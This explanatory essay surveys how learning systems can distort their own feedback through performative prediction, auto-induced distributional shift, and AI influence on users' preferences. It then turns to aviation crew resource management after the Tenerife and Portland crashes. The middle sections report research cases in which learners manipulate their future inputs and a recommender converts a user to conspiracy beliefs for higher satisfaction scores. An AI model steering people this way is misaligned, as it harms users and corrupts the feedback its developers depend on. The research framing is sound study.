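How much this matters depends on the design. The post distinguishes bounded updates, which keep a system close to the version its developers tested, from unbounded ones, which can move it arbitrarily far from that version. Developers can read and delete notes stored as text, so they could find and remove flattery there much more easily than in billions of weights. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, although competition from open models might push them to. Learning after release could also help, because developers could correct a system's mistakes soon after noticing them.

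### Pooled records, patience and exit

A ruler hears from a few dozen people, while the developer of a popular AI system can collect the reactions of millions. Averaging more reactions reduces random errors but not errors that people share. Suppose people rate answers on a ten-point scale. Each person's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone also tends to rate the system's usual style of answer half a point too high. The random error in the average of *n* ratings is 2/√*n*. With 16 raters it is 0.5, the same size as the shared error. With a million it is 0.002, but the average is still about half a point too high.

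A developer with enough records could compare the ratings of people who rely on the system with those of people who don't, a comparison that a ruler's court is too small to allow. A gap between the two groups might reveal an error shared by those who rely on the system. This works only if the records show who relies on it and if the second group is large enough and competent to judge.

A machine also takes no offence, so its users need not fear that the truth will anger it. This removes one reason to flatter, though Prendergast's model produces yes-men without assuming that the boss has a temper. Users can usually leave, which Saddam's officers could not safely do, but users who leave stop sending complaints.

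### What would have to be true

A system is fully exempt only if nothing its users do affects its memory, its weights or the training of its successors, in which case it learns nothing useful from them. A system that does learn from its users could still be exempt in practice if enough of its judges gained nothing by favouring particular answers and the developer could tell who those judges were. Independent evidence would also have to expose the errors that the judges share, and the developer would have to be able to find and undo whatever the system learned from bad feedback. These conditions concern the system's information, not its motives, so the exemption could fail even if Yudkowsky is right about power.

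## The view that a learning system spoils its own feedback

On this view, feedback can go wrong even when everyone who gives it is honest and wants nothing from the system. A learning system influences the people it learns from. It helps decide what they read, watch or buy, then treats their later behaviour as evidence about them, although that behaviour partly reflects the system's earlier choices.

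A bank might use a model to predict who will default on a loan. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. If the customer then defaults, the bank records a correct prediction. The next version of the model learns from feedback that the earlier version influenced, even though the customer never tried to please or deceive anyone.

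### Performative prediction

The bank example comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. Most theory of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a *distribution map*, written *D*(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and *D*(θ) is the data that the world produces once a model with those parameters is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it brings about:

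PR(θ) = the average of loss(*z*; θ) over data *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data that test them. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining repeatedly, each time on data the current model produced.

Suppose a system estimates how highly users will rate its answers, on a scale that starts at zero and has no top. Judged independently, the answers are worth 0.4. But the system's own estimate influences users, perhaps because the system shows its confidence next to each answer, so the average rating is 0.4 plus half the estimate. Each retraining then sets the new estimate equal to the last average rating.

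| Retrainings so far | System's estimate | Users' average rating | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| After many | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The estimate settles at 0.8, twice the independent merit of the answers, and the system then predicts the ratings perfectly. A developer who watched only the prediction error would see it halve with every retraining, even though the answers never improved.

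Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. In the example, 0.8 is the only stable estimate. They prove that retraining always reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / *L*

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning how sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
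- *L* is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change.

A sharply curved loss keeps the retrained model close to the best fit, and low sensitivity keeps the best fit from moving far between rounds. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε*L*/γ. With squared error, γ and *L* are both 2, so the leak in the example has to be below 1 for the estimates to converge. It is 0.5, so the gap halves each round. With a leak of 1.2, the estimates would run 0.4, 0.88, 1.46 and keep growing.

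Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions does not hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. They also used the credit records of 18,357 people to simulate a lender whose applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people could alter little and failed to settle when they could alter a lot. The theorem guaranteed settling only for the lowest sensitivity they tried, so it is conservative.

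The applicants in that simulation manipulate their records on purpose and the bank's customer who defaults does not, but the theory represents both cases with a distribution map. Flattery by dependents would be another way the data change in response to the learner, so the theorem would apply to it too.

### Predicting people or steering them

Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest performative risk *performatively optimal*, and a stable model may not be optimal. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time without a prediction, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the true chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable model predicts 62.5%, and the coin lands heads that often. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time.

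The optimal model exaggerates because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the stable model. This tiny gain comes from changing the coin, not from knowing more about it. If the coin were a person, the model would score better by making that person more predictable. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish between lowering error by learning about the target and lowering it by steering the target. They link steering to market power and review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can move people through its predictions.

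Ordinary retraining fits a model to the latest data without accounting for how the model affects that data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss is well behaved. The difference between the two matters most when a system has a lot of influence and its developers train it to take the long-run effects of its behaviour into account.

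### Whether retraining can still find the merit

The estimate of 0.8 in the example is too high, but it still depends on the true figure of 0.4. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a general version of this arithmetic, where an outcome combines the model's own prediction with a *stable signal* that the model cannot affect, such as the quality of a video. With retraining, the estimate settles at merit / (1 − leak), which is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 in the example. If the leak is the same for every answer, each estimate is too high by the same factor, so the best answer still ranks first.

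Hardt also shows that a developer can work out the leak from three successive estimates. In the example, the estimate rose by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so the leak is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the merit is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Developers can also add a penalty for large estimates. A penalty of size δ changes the settling point to merit / (1 + δ − leak), and a large enough δ makes retraining settle however strong the leak is. With δ = 0.5, the example settles at 0.4. Users would then rate the answers 0.6, so the system's estimate would match the answers' merit but be too low as a prediction of the ratings. A developer who judged the system by how well it predicted ratings would probably remove the penalty.

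This is the strongest reply to the view that learning systems spoil their own feedback, because it shows that the system's influence need not hide the truth. Hardt sets out two of its limits. One is that the leak may differ from one kind of answer to another. If answer A has a merit of 0.5 and a leak of 0.2, and answer B has a merit of 0.4 and a leak of 0.5, A settles at 0.625 and B at 0.8, so the worse answer ends up with the higher score. Uneven leaks seem likely for AI systems, because the system's own confidence probably counts for more where users cannot test the answer.

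The leak may also change between rounds, as it does when a system's influence is growing, and then three estimates are no longer enough to determine it. The next table keeps the merit at 0.4 and varies only the leak.

| Leak | Estimate after many retrainings | Share of the rating that comes from merit | Retrainings needed to get within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 75% | 4 |
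| 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 7 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 25% | 17 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 10% | 44 |

If the leak grows with influence, a smaller share of the feedback concerns the answers themselves, and retraining takes much longer to settle. Real rating scales also have a maximum. If it were 1 and the leak were 0.75, answers with merits of 0.3 and 0.4 would both be rated 1, and the ratings would no longer show which was better.

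Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text written by their predecessors. If a fixed share of every new training set is genuine human text, the model moves steadily towards the human pattern. With 10% genuine text, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 rounds. With no genuine text, the model stays where it started. So even a little independent evidence can correct a learner, provided that the learner has not already shaped that evidence. Text by people who draft everything with the same model may not meet this condition.

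### Incentives to change one's own inputs

Perdomo's retraining takes the shifted data as given, but some training methods reward a learner for causing the shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by understanding its readers better or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

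Krueger and colleagues designed two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to test when a learner takes the second route. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other number is zero in the next round. The bad guess adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the error in the next round, so it can easily lower the total error over the two rounds.

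In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The developers want it to consider only the present round, so it should always defect.

Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms nearly always behaved as intended, because they adjusted only to the immediate error or reward. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their training settings. Although the outer loop used the same measure of performance, the learners now often sacrificed present results to improve their future inputs. They did this more often when replacements were more frequent and populations were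 larger.

The outer loop had this effect even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it already benefits from the better conditions it created. The outer loop copies that learner because its score is high, although no part of the process planned ahead.

Developers run a similar outer loop when they keep the best-rated version of a model, and this can favour the version whose users have grown most accustomed to it.

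Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that improves its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage when the learners are compared. Swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and short intervals.

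It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news service in which showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers returned more often if they liked what they saw. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can speed it up. The effect appeared only in learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the drift.

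### When the AI can change what people want

Hardt's reply needs some merit that the system cannot affect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when the system can change people's standards as well. Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that a person's reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is for them, stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time and in response to the AI's actions.

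In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would become a believer and want more. Showing them scores −100 the first time, by Bob's original preferences, and +100 each time after that, by his new ones. If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time, the scores cancel over two rounds, and over any longer period its best strategy is to convert him.

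Bob's later feedback is sincere and accurately reports what he now wants, so retraining on it would not undo the change. Judging the system by his initial preferences does not solve the problem either. If he was already a believer when the developers recorded those preferences, the system would keep him a believer and reverse any change of mind.

Making the system care only about the immediate future removes the incentive to convert Bob but can create others. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement today but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers might use. Each could either reward influence that people would object to or make the system so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage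 to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

These examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly how Bob's preferences change. An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), measures the effect in a simulation. One recommender scored 7.49 by its simulated users' final preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 by the final preferences and 6.21 by the initial ones. A company that measured only its users' current satisfaction would choose the recommender without the penalty, which had changed their preferences more.

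### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems offer the best real test so far, because many already learn continually from large numbers of users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform tried to discourage late-night viewing by promoting short videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Users who got the promotion watched 14.75% more late at night than the control group during the campaign week, and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended.

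Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected almost no evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign forced it to show these videos, users responded, and the recommender adjusted. The researchers infer this from what users saw and watched before and after the campaign. For example, feeds gave more weight to related content even after the platform stopped promoting the reminders.

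The experiment supports the view that a learner's own choices can hide evidence from it, but here the hidden evidence was favorable. Feedback from users can therefore be too low as well as too high. The correction improved only the platform's knowledge of what people would watch, and gave no information about whether they would rather have been asleep.

Evidence on longer loops comes mostly from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that each simulated user consumed a narrower range of things over time, with every recommender and dataset tested. The share of users who followed the recommendations mainly changed the starting level of diversity and had little effect on the later decline. If real systems behaved like this, even a little-used recommender would narrow its users' habits.

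Real users may not behave like simulated ones, since simulations depend on assumptions about how people react. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that even large experiments on real platforms have reached opposite conclusions. These experiments usually run too briefly to show slow changes. People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to data that shift from both causes and work out when repeated retraining can keep up.

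### Whether the maths shows corruption

Some shifts are harmless or even the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm that makes drivers brake, so the crash it predicted never happens. Shifts can also limit themselves. Suppose that high estimates disappoint users, so half of the estimate is subtracted from the rating instead of added to it. Successive estimates would then be 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, and would settle at about 0.27. This is below the system's merit of 0.4, but the error would not keep growing.

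An accurate prediction can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predictions, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, which makes the model better at telling long survivors from short ones. In other cases, a model loses accuracy because doctors used it well and prevented the outcome it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy after release does not show whether a model helps patients.

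Developers can't always tell from a system's predictions whether it has influenced its own data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

The people who remain in the data may also give a misleading picture. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists loops in which a group appears less and less often in the training data until it disappears, and notes that a loop can also arise when developers collect training data from the same people who later rely on the model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what an app's existing users can reveal about everyone who might use it. In their worst case, existing users confirm the app's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.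 But they also find that retraining on the distorted sample can sometimes improve what the developer can guarantee about everyone else.

The mathematics proves that a learning system can confirm its own estimates, but not that the feedback is corrupt. To call it corrupt, one also has to know what the answers are worth apart from the ratings. In the worked example, users do give ratings of 0.8, and the equations are the same whatever the reason. If a video platform gives a film a better position and people watch more of it, the extra watch time is real, but if a confident tone makes users rate a wrong answer more highly, the extra 0.4 is an error. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, since the AI's influence can look welcome if a different story is attached to the same numbers.

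A developer could measure part of this directly by hiding the system's estimate from a random group of users, who in the example would rate the answers 0.4. The comparison would stop working if long use of the system had changed what users consider a good answer, because the group that couldn't see the estimate would still judge by the changed standards.

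## The view that honest feedback can be designed, with airline cockpits as the main case

One way to get honest feedback is to hide a system's estimate from some of its users. Airlines have worked on a similar problem for decades. A captain commands the first officer, the second pilot, but also depends on them to point out mistakes. Around 1980, airlines began teaching captains to ask for criticism and junior crew to offer it. The training is based on the view that people stay quiet before authority largely because of how their work is set up, so a better set-up can get them to speak.

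Cockpits are a good test of this view because a first officer who keeps quiet about a captain's mistake may die as a result. In Prendergast's theory, a worker shifts his report because he is rewarded for agreeing, but nobody on board gains by agreeing that an aircraft has enough fuel when it doesn't. If crews still hold back, some of the cause must be deference, unclear duties or not knowing how to object, and training might change all of these.

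### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and many flights went to Tenerife instead. When Las Palmas reopened, parked aircraft still blocked Tenerife's taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway. A Boeing 747 of the Dutch airline KLM went first, turned round at the far end and prepared to take off. A Pan Am 747 was following it along the runway in low cloud, and the controllers could see neither aircraft.

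*Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reproduces the cockpit recordings. The KLM first officer told his captain to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said he knew that and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain released the brakes while the first officer was still reading the route back.

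The first officer ended his message with "we're now at takeoff". The controller answered "Okay" and, two seconds later, told KLM to stand by. At that moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a shrill noise over both.

The next exchange came through clearly. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they agreed. The KLM flight engineer, who monitored the aircraft's systems, asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither of his colleagues objected again. The two aircraft collided about thirteen seconds later, killing 583 people, more than in any other aviation accident.

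Other people had all the information the captain needed. The controller knew he had not cleared KLM for take-off, the Pan Am crew knew where they were, and the engineer had drawn the right conclusion from the radio. Less than a minute earlier, the first officer had successfully corrected the captain about a missing step, which the captain could fix with one radio call. Acting on the engineer's doubt would have meant abandoning a take-off already under way, and the engineer phrased it as a question that the captain could dismiss with one word.

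*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) blamed the captain for taking off without clearance, not obeying the instruction to stand by, not stopping when Pan Am reported being on the runway, and his answer to the engineer. The Spanish investigators thought his great prestige had perhaps made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making such an error. They also listed as pressures the worsening weather and new Dutch limits on working hours, which were so strict that a captain could be prosecuted for exceeding them. The radio wording was also poor, and when the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first heard the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood that "at takeoff" meant the aircraft was already moving.

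McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) discuss the organizational scholar Karl Weick's theory that people under stress fall back on the habits they learned first. The KLM captain had been an instructor for more than ten years. In simulator training the instructor also plays the controller and issues the take-off instructions, so he may have reverted to clearing himself for take-off. His colleagues may have reverted to being too subordinate. Nobody on the KLM aircraft survived to confirm this, so deference is a plausible but unproven part of the explanation.

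### Portland, 1978

The second accident happened more slowly. On 28 December 1978, the landing gear of United Airlines Flight 173 came down with a thump as the aircraft approached Portland, Oregon. Only the green light for the nose gear came on, so the cockpit lights did not confirm that the main gear had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and prepared the 181 passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed about six miles short of the runway, killing ten people.

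The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, described the case in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The aircraft began circling with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for roughly an hour. The crew read the fuel gauges aloud several times. The third column in the table below divides each reading by the burn rate to give the minutes of fuel left, a calculation that no one in the cockpit is recorded as doing.

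| Time (p.m.) | Fuel the crew read out | Minutes left | What the captain did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:49 | 5,000 pounds | 23 | Planned on another fifteen minutes in the air |
| 5:57 | 4,000 pounds | 18 | Sent the flight engineer to see how the cabin was getting on |
| 6:02 | 3,000 pounds | 14 | Talked about what to do if the gear collapsed on landing |

All three readings imply that the fuel would run out between about 6:12 and 6:16. The aircraft crashed at about 6:15.

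The captain therefore knew how much fuel was left but not what that meant, and his crew came close to telling him. At 5:50 he asked for landing figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel on landing. Fifteen minutes would have used 3,300 of the 5,000 pounds and left about 1,700. The engineer replied that this was "not enough" and would leave them low on fuel, but then gave the captain figures based on 3,000 pounds. At 6:01 the first officer accepted a heading that took them away from the airport, and no one suggested turning back.

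At 6:06, an engine began to fail as the captain announced that they would land in about five minutes. The first officer told him twice that they were losing an engine. Each time the captain asked why, and the answer was "Fuel." The aircraft was then about nineteen miles from the airport. The first officer did not say plainly that they had to land until after the engine had stopped.

The NTSB thought a captain's stature and style could put "subtle pressure on his crew to conform to his way of thinking". It also treated a first officer's silence as feedback, which reinforces the captain's mistake if he takes it as a sign that his judgment is right. But the investigators did not decide whether the two junior men had failed to communicate the danger or had not understood it. They leaned towards the second explanation, because they believed a crew who knew how much fuel was left would have talked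 about the time remaining. No one had been assigned to watch the fuel, and everyone was absorbed in the landing gear.

United's manual already told crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but that instruction had not been enough.

### The authority gradient

The *authority gradient* is the gap in standing between two people who work together. When the gap is large, the junior person speaks late, hints or stays silent, and the senior person doesn't ask. The British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards applied the idea to cockpits in the 1970s. AVweb's *Close-Up* describes captains of the 1960s and 1970s who treated their colleagues as underlings and expected them to speak only when spoken to.

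Giving pilots equal authority causes other problems, because they can disagree until it is too late, or each can assume that the other is in charge. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic while its captain was resting. The two co-pilots at times moved their separate control sticks at once, and neither took firm charge. All 228 people on board died. A good cockpit has a moderate authority gradient, with one person who decides and others who will contradict that person. The designers of airline training wanted captains to keep their authority and receive more information, which is close to the compromise Machiavelli looked for in a prince's council.

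### Crew resource management as procedure

In 1979 the NTSB urged the FAA to have airlines train their crews in managing the flight deck, with "participative management" for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else. That year NASA held a workshop on the same subject for airlines and researchers, and United began a full training programme in 1981. The method's name changed from cockpit resource management to *crew resource management* (CRM) because it came to include cabin crew and others outside the cockpit.

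*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm, 1999) describes how the training later changed. The first courses borrowed from corporate management seminars and tried to correct individual styles, such as those of overbearing captains or timid first officers. Some pilots mocked them as charm school. Later courses dropped much of the psychology and taught teamwork on specific flying problems, often with whole crews in a simulator. In the 1990s airlines wrote the desired behaviour into checklists and standard procedures. In the last stage the paper describes, crews are trained to catch errors early, on the assumption that they will always make them.

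The method that came out of this has several parts, and they work on different causes of silence.

A captain starts with a briefing, explaining the plan and asking the others to speak up if they see something wrong. Because this request comes before anyone has made a mistake, a first officer who objects later is doing what the captain asked, and the objection is less of an affront.

Crew members also learn to raise an objection in steps. Airlines teach various versions. Applied to the 4,000 pounds of fuel on Flight 173, the steps might run like this:

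1. Ask about the problem: how much fuel is left?
2. State the concern and what it means: 4,000 pounds will last about 18 minutes.
3. Propose an action: turn towards the airport now.
4. Insist on an answer, and warn that the engines will stop if the aircraft doesn't turn.
5. Take control if the captain still doesn't respond and the danger is immediate.

The first officer on Flight 173 took the first step several times but never reached the second. The steps help a nervous junior crew member because each is only a little stronger than the last and the whole crew has learned them, so a captain who hears a warning at the fourth step knows what comes next. The last step would have been unusually easy for the first officer, since he had been flying the aircraft when the trouble began.

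A third part of the design divides the work, so that one pilot flies while the other, the *monitoring pilot*, watches the instruments, the flight path and the first pilot's actions, and calls out any departure from agreed limits. If the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set height on the approach, the monitoring pilot must say so and the crew must break off the landing. Because the call is required, it reveals nothing about the junior pilot's opinion of the captain. In the economists' terms, the procedure removes much of the choice about what to report, so the monitoring pilot has less room to distort the report.

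### Reporting without punishment

Briefings and standard calls help crews deal with mistakes during a flight. Airlines and regulators also want to hear about mistakes that did no harm, but the people who made them have good reason to hide them. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

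The main design choice was to have one body collect the reports and another punish violations. The FAA had started a scheme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Machiavelli's prince had to be adviser, judge and punisher at once, so his courtiers could never be sure in which role he was listening to them.

Confidential reports help identify kinds of error but are a poor guide to how common they are, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. NASA researchers analysed 107 ASRS reports about competing tasks and identified 21 types of routine work involved. To estimate roughly how often attention fails, they used NTSB investigations instead, and concluded that nearly half of the accidents attributed to crew error involved interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with a single task. The Portland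 crash fits this description at least as well as it fits that of a timid crew. Even with encouragement, people can't report what they haven't noticed, which is one reason CRM came to include the division of tasks as well as assertiveness.

### Which pilot was flying

If deference causes accidents, more of them should happen when the captain is flying, because the first officer then has to correct a superior. When the first officer is flying, the captain can easily correct mistakes.

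The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) classified crew members' errors in 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 to learn whether deficiencies in the aviation system lay behind the errors of individual crews. The captain had been flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Airline pilots usually take turns flying, so the expected number is about half. If captains flew exactly half of all flights and the risk were the same whoever was flying, there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a count of 30 or more. In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's error.

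The gap is too large to be luck, but deference is only one possible explanation. Captains may keep difficult flights, such as those in bad weather, for themselves, and the NTSB had no matching sample of safe flights to check this. Flying also takes attention, so a captain at the controls may understand the overall situation less well. Florian Jentsch and colleagues found some support for this in *Who Is Flying This Plane Anyway?* (1999), a study of more than 300 incident reports. Captains had lost track of the situation more often when they were flying than when they were monitoring.

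Both explanations support giving the first officer the controls when conditions are hard, so that the captain is free to watch. Some airlines do this for approaches in poor visibility, but it isn't a complete answer. At Portland the first officer had been flying, and the captain still focused on the wrong problem.

A later count by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, covered 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995, which included years after crew resource management (CRM) training had spread among the large carriers. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of the accidents, and in about 15 of those the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. One was a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994 that killed 37 people. The wind changed suddenly, the captain gave the first officer a wrong order, and the first officer did not question it. Such cases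 show that crews do not always apply the training under pressure. The count can't show how many accidents the training prevented, because it leaves out flights on which the crew caught an error in time.

In 1989 an engine on a United DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and destroyed the hydraulic systems that moved the controls. The crew and an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger worked out together how to steer the aircraft to Sioux City. More than 100 people died in the crash landing, but almost 200 survived. AVweb presents this as a demonstration of the value of CRM. It is a single case, and nobody can know what a crew without CRM training would have done.

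### What the training changes

Researchers who evaluate training usually separate four results: whether people liked it, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organization does better. There is less evidence for crew resource management (CRM) training at each step.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Participants generally liked the courses, learned from them and, often in simulators, behaved more as the trainers wanted. Salas and colleagues could not establish whether the training made airlines safer. When they reviewed 28 further studies in 2006, the results for learning and behaviour were more mixed, and the effect on safety was still unclear.

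*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008), a meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues, found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Only those 16 studies reported enough statistics to use, and very few had measured anything at the level of the organization. Attitudes are also the easiest result for trainees to report favourably, since a pilot who has just spent two days hearing that captains should welcome criticism knows which answers are expected. The behavioural results are more convincing because observers rated what crews did, although crews may behave better than usual when they know someone is watching.

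Surgery has provided some of the best evidence on outcomes, because operations and deaths are frequent enough to count. It also started with a steeper hierarchy than aviation. Bryan Sexton, Eric Thomas and Robert Helmreich surveyed more than 30,000 airline crew and about 1,000 medical staff for *Error, Stress, and Teamwork in Medicine and Aviation* (2000), and asked whether junior team members should refrain from questioning senior ones. Nearly all the pilots rejected this, but only 55% of consultant surgeons did.

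The US veterans' health service later trained its operating-room staff in methods taken from CRM, including briefings before an operation, debriefings after it, and ways to challenge a colleague. Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had done the training with 34 that had not yet started, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010). Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so those trained early may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is much better than any available for airlines.

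A less encouraging result came from Ontario, where hospitals adopted a surgical safety checklist that includes a short team briefing. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals in the months before and after adoption. The rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many hospitals had introduced the form without much training, and staff can tick a box for a conversation they never had. The contrast with the veterans' hospitals therefore fits the idea that practice matters more than paperwork, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies differed in many other respects.

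### Objections from accident rates, fading and culture

Flying became much safer while crew resource management (CRM) was spreading, and some of its supporters give it part of the credit. Aircraft and engines also became more reliable in those decades, warning systems alerted pilots when they were about to hit the ground, and simulators improved. Most large airlines adopted CRM within a few years of each other, which left no good comparison group.

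Accidents are also too rare for a single airline to learn much from its own record. Suppose an airline flies 500,000 flights a year and averages one crew-caused accident per million flights. It should expect five such accidents in ten years, or two or three if training halved the risk. But even if the training did nothing, the airline would have about a one in eight chance of two or fewer in a decade. A real reduction in accidents may therefore be impossible to detect at this scale.

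The benefits also seem to wear off. Helmreich and colleagues reported that pilots' acceptance of the training's basic ideas declined in the years afterward, even with refresher courses. A small minority rejected the ideas from the start, and some of them had worse attitudes after the training than before. These were probably the captains who most needed it. One response is to rely more on fixed procedures, which can require crew members to call out an unsafe approach however anyone feels about the training.

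Researchers disagree about how much national culture affects whether junior pilots speak up. Helmreich and Merritt surveyed pilots in many countries and found large differences in how willing juniors were to question a captain. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the idea famous in *Outliers* (2008), where he linked the 1997 crash of a Korean Air flight in Guam to deference in Korean society. The NTSB's more ordinary findings included a poorly briefed approach, a tired captain, colleagues who did not cross-check him, weak training at the airline, and a ground-based warning system that the FAA had restricted.

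The Tenerife crew was Dutch and the Portland crew American, and researchers usually rank both countries among the less deferential, which counts against a strong cultural explanation. Korean Air also improved its safety record after it reformed its training, while its pilots were still mostly Korean. Culture may well affect how much training an airline needs and which form works, but the evidence gives little reason to think that it determines the result.

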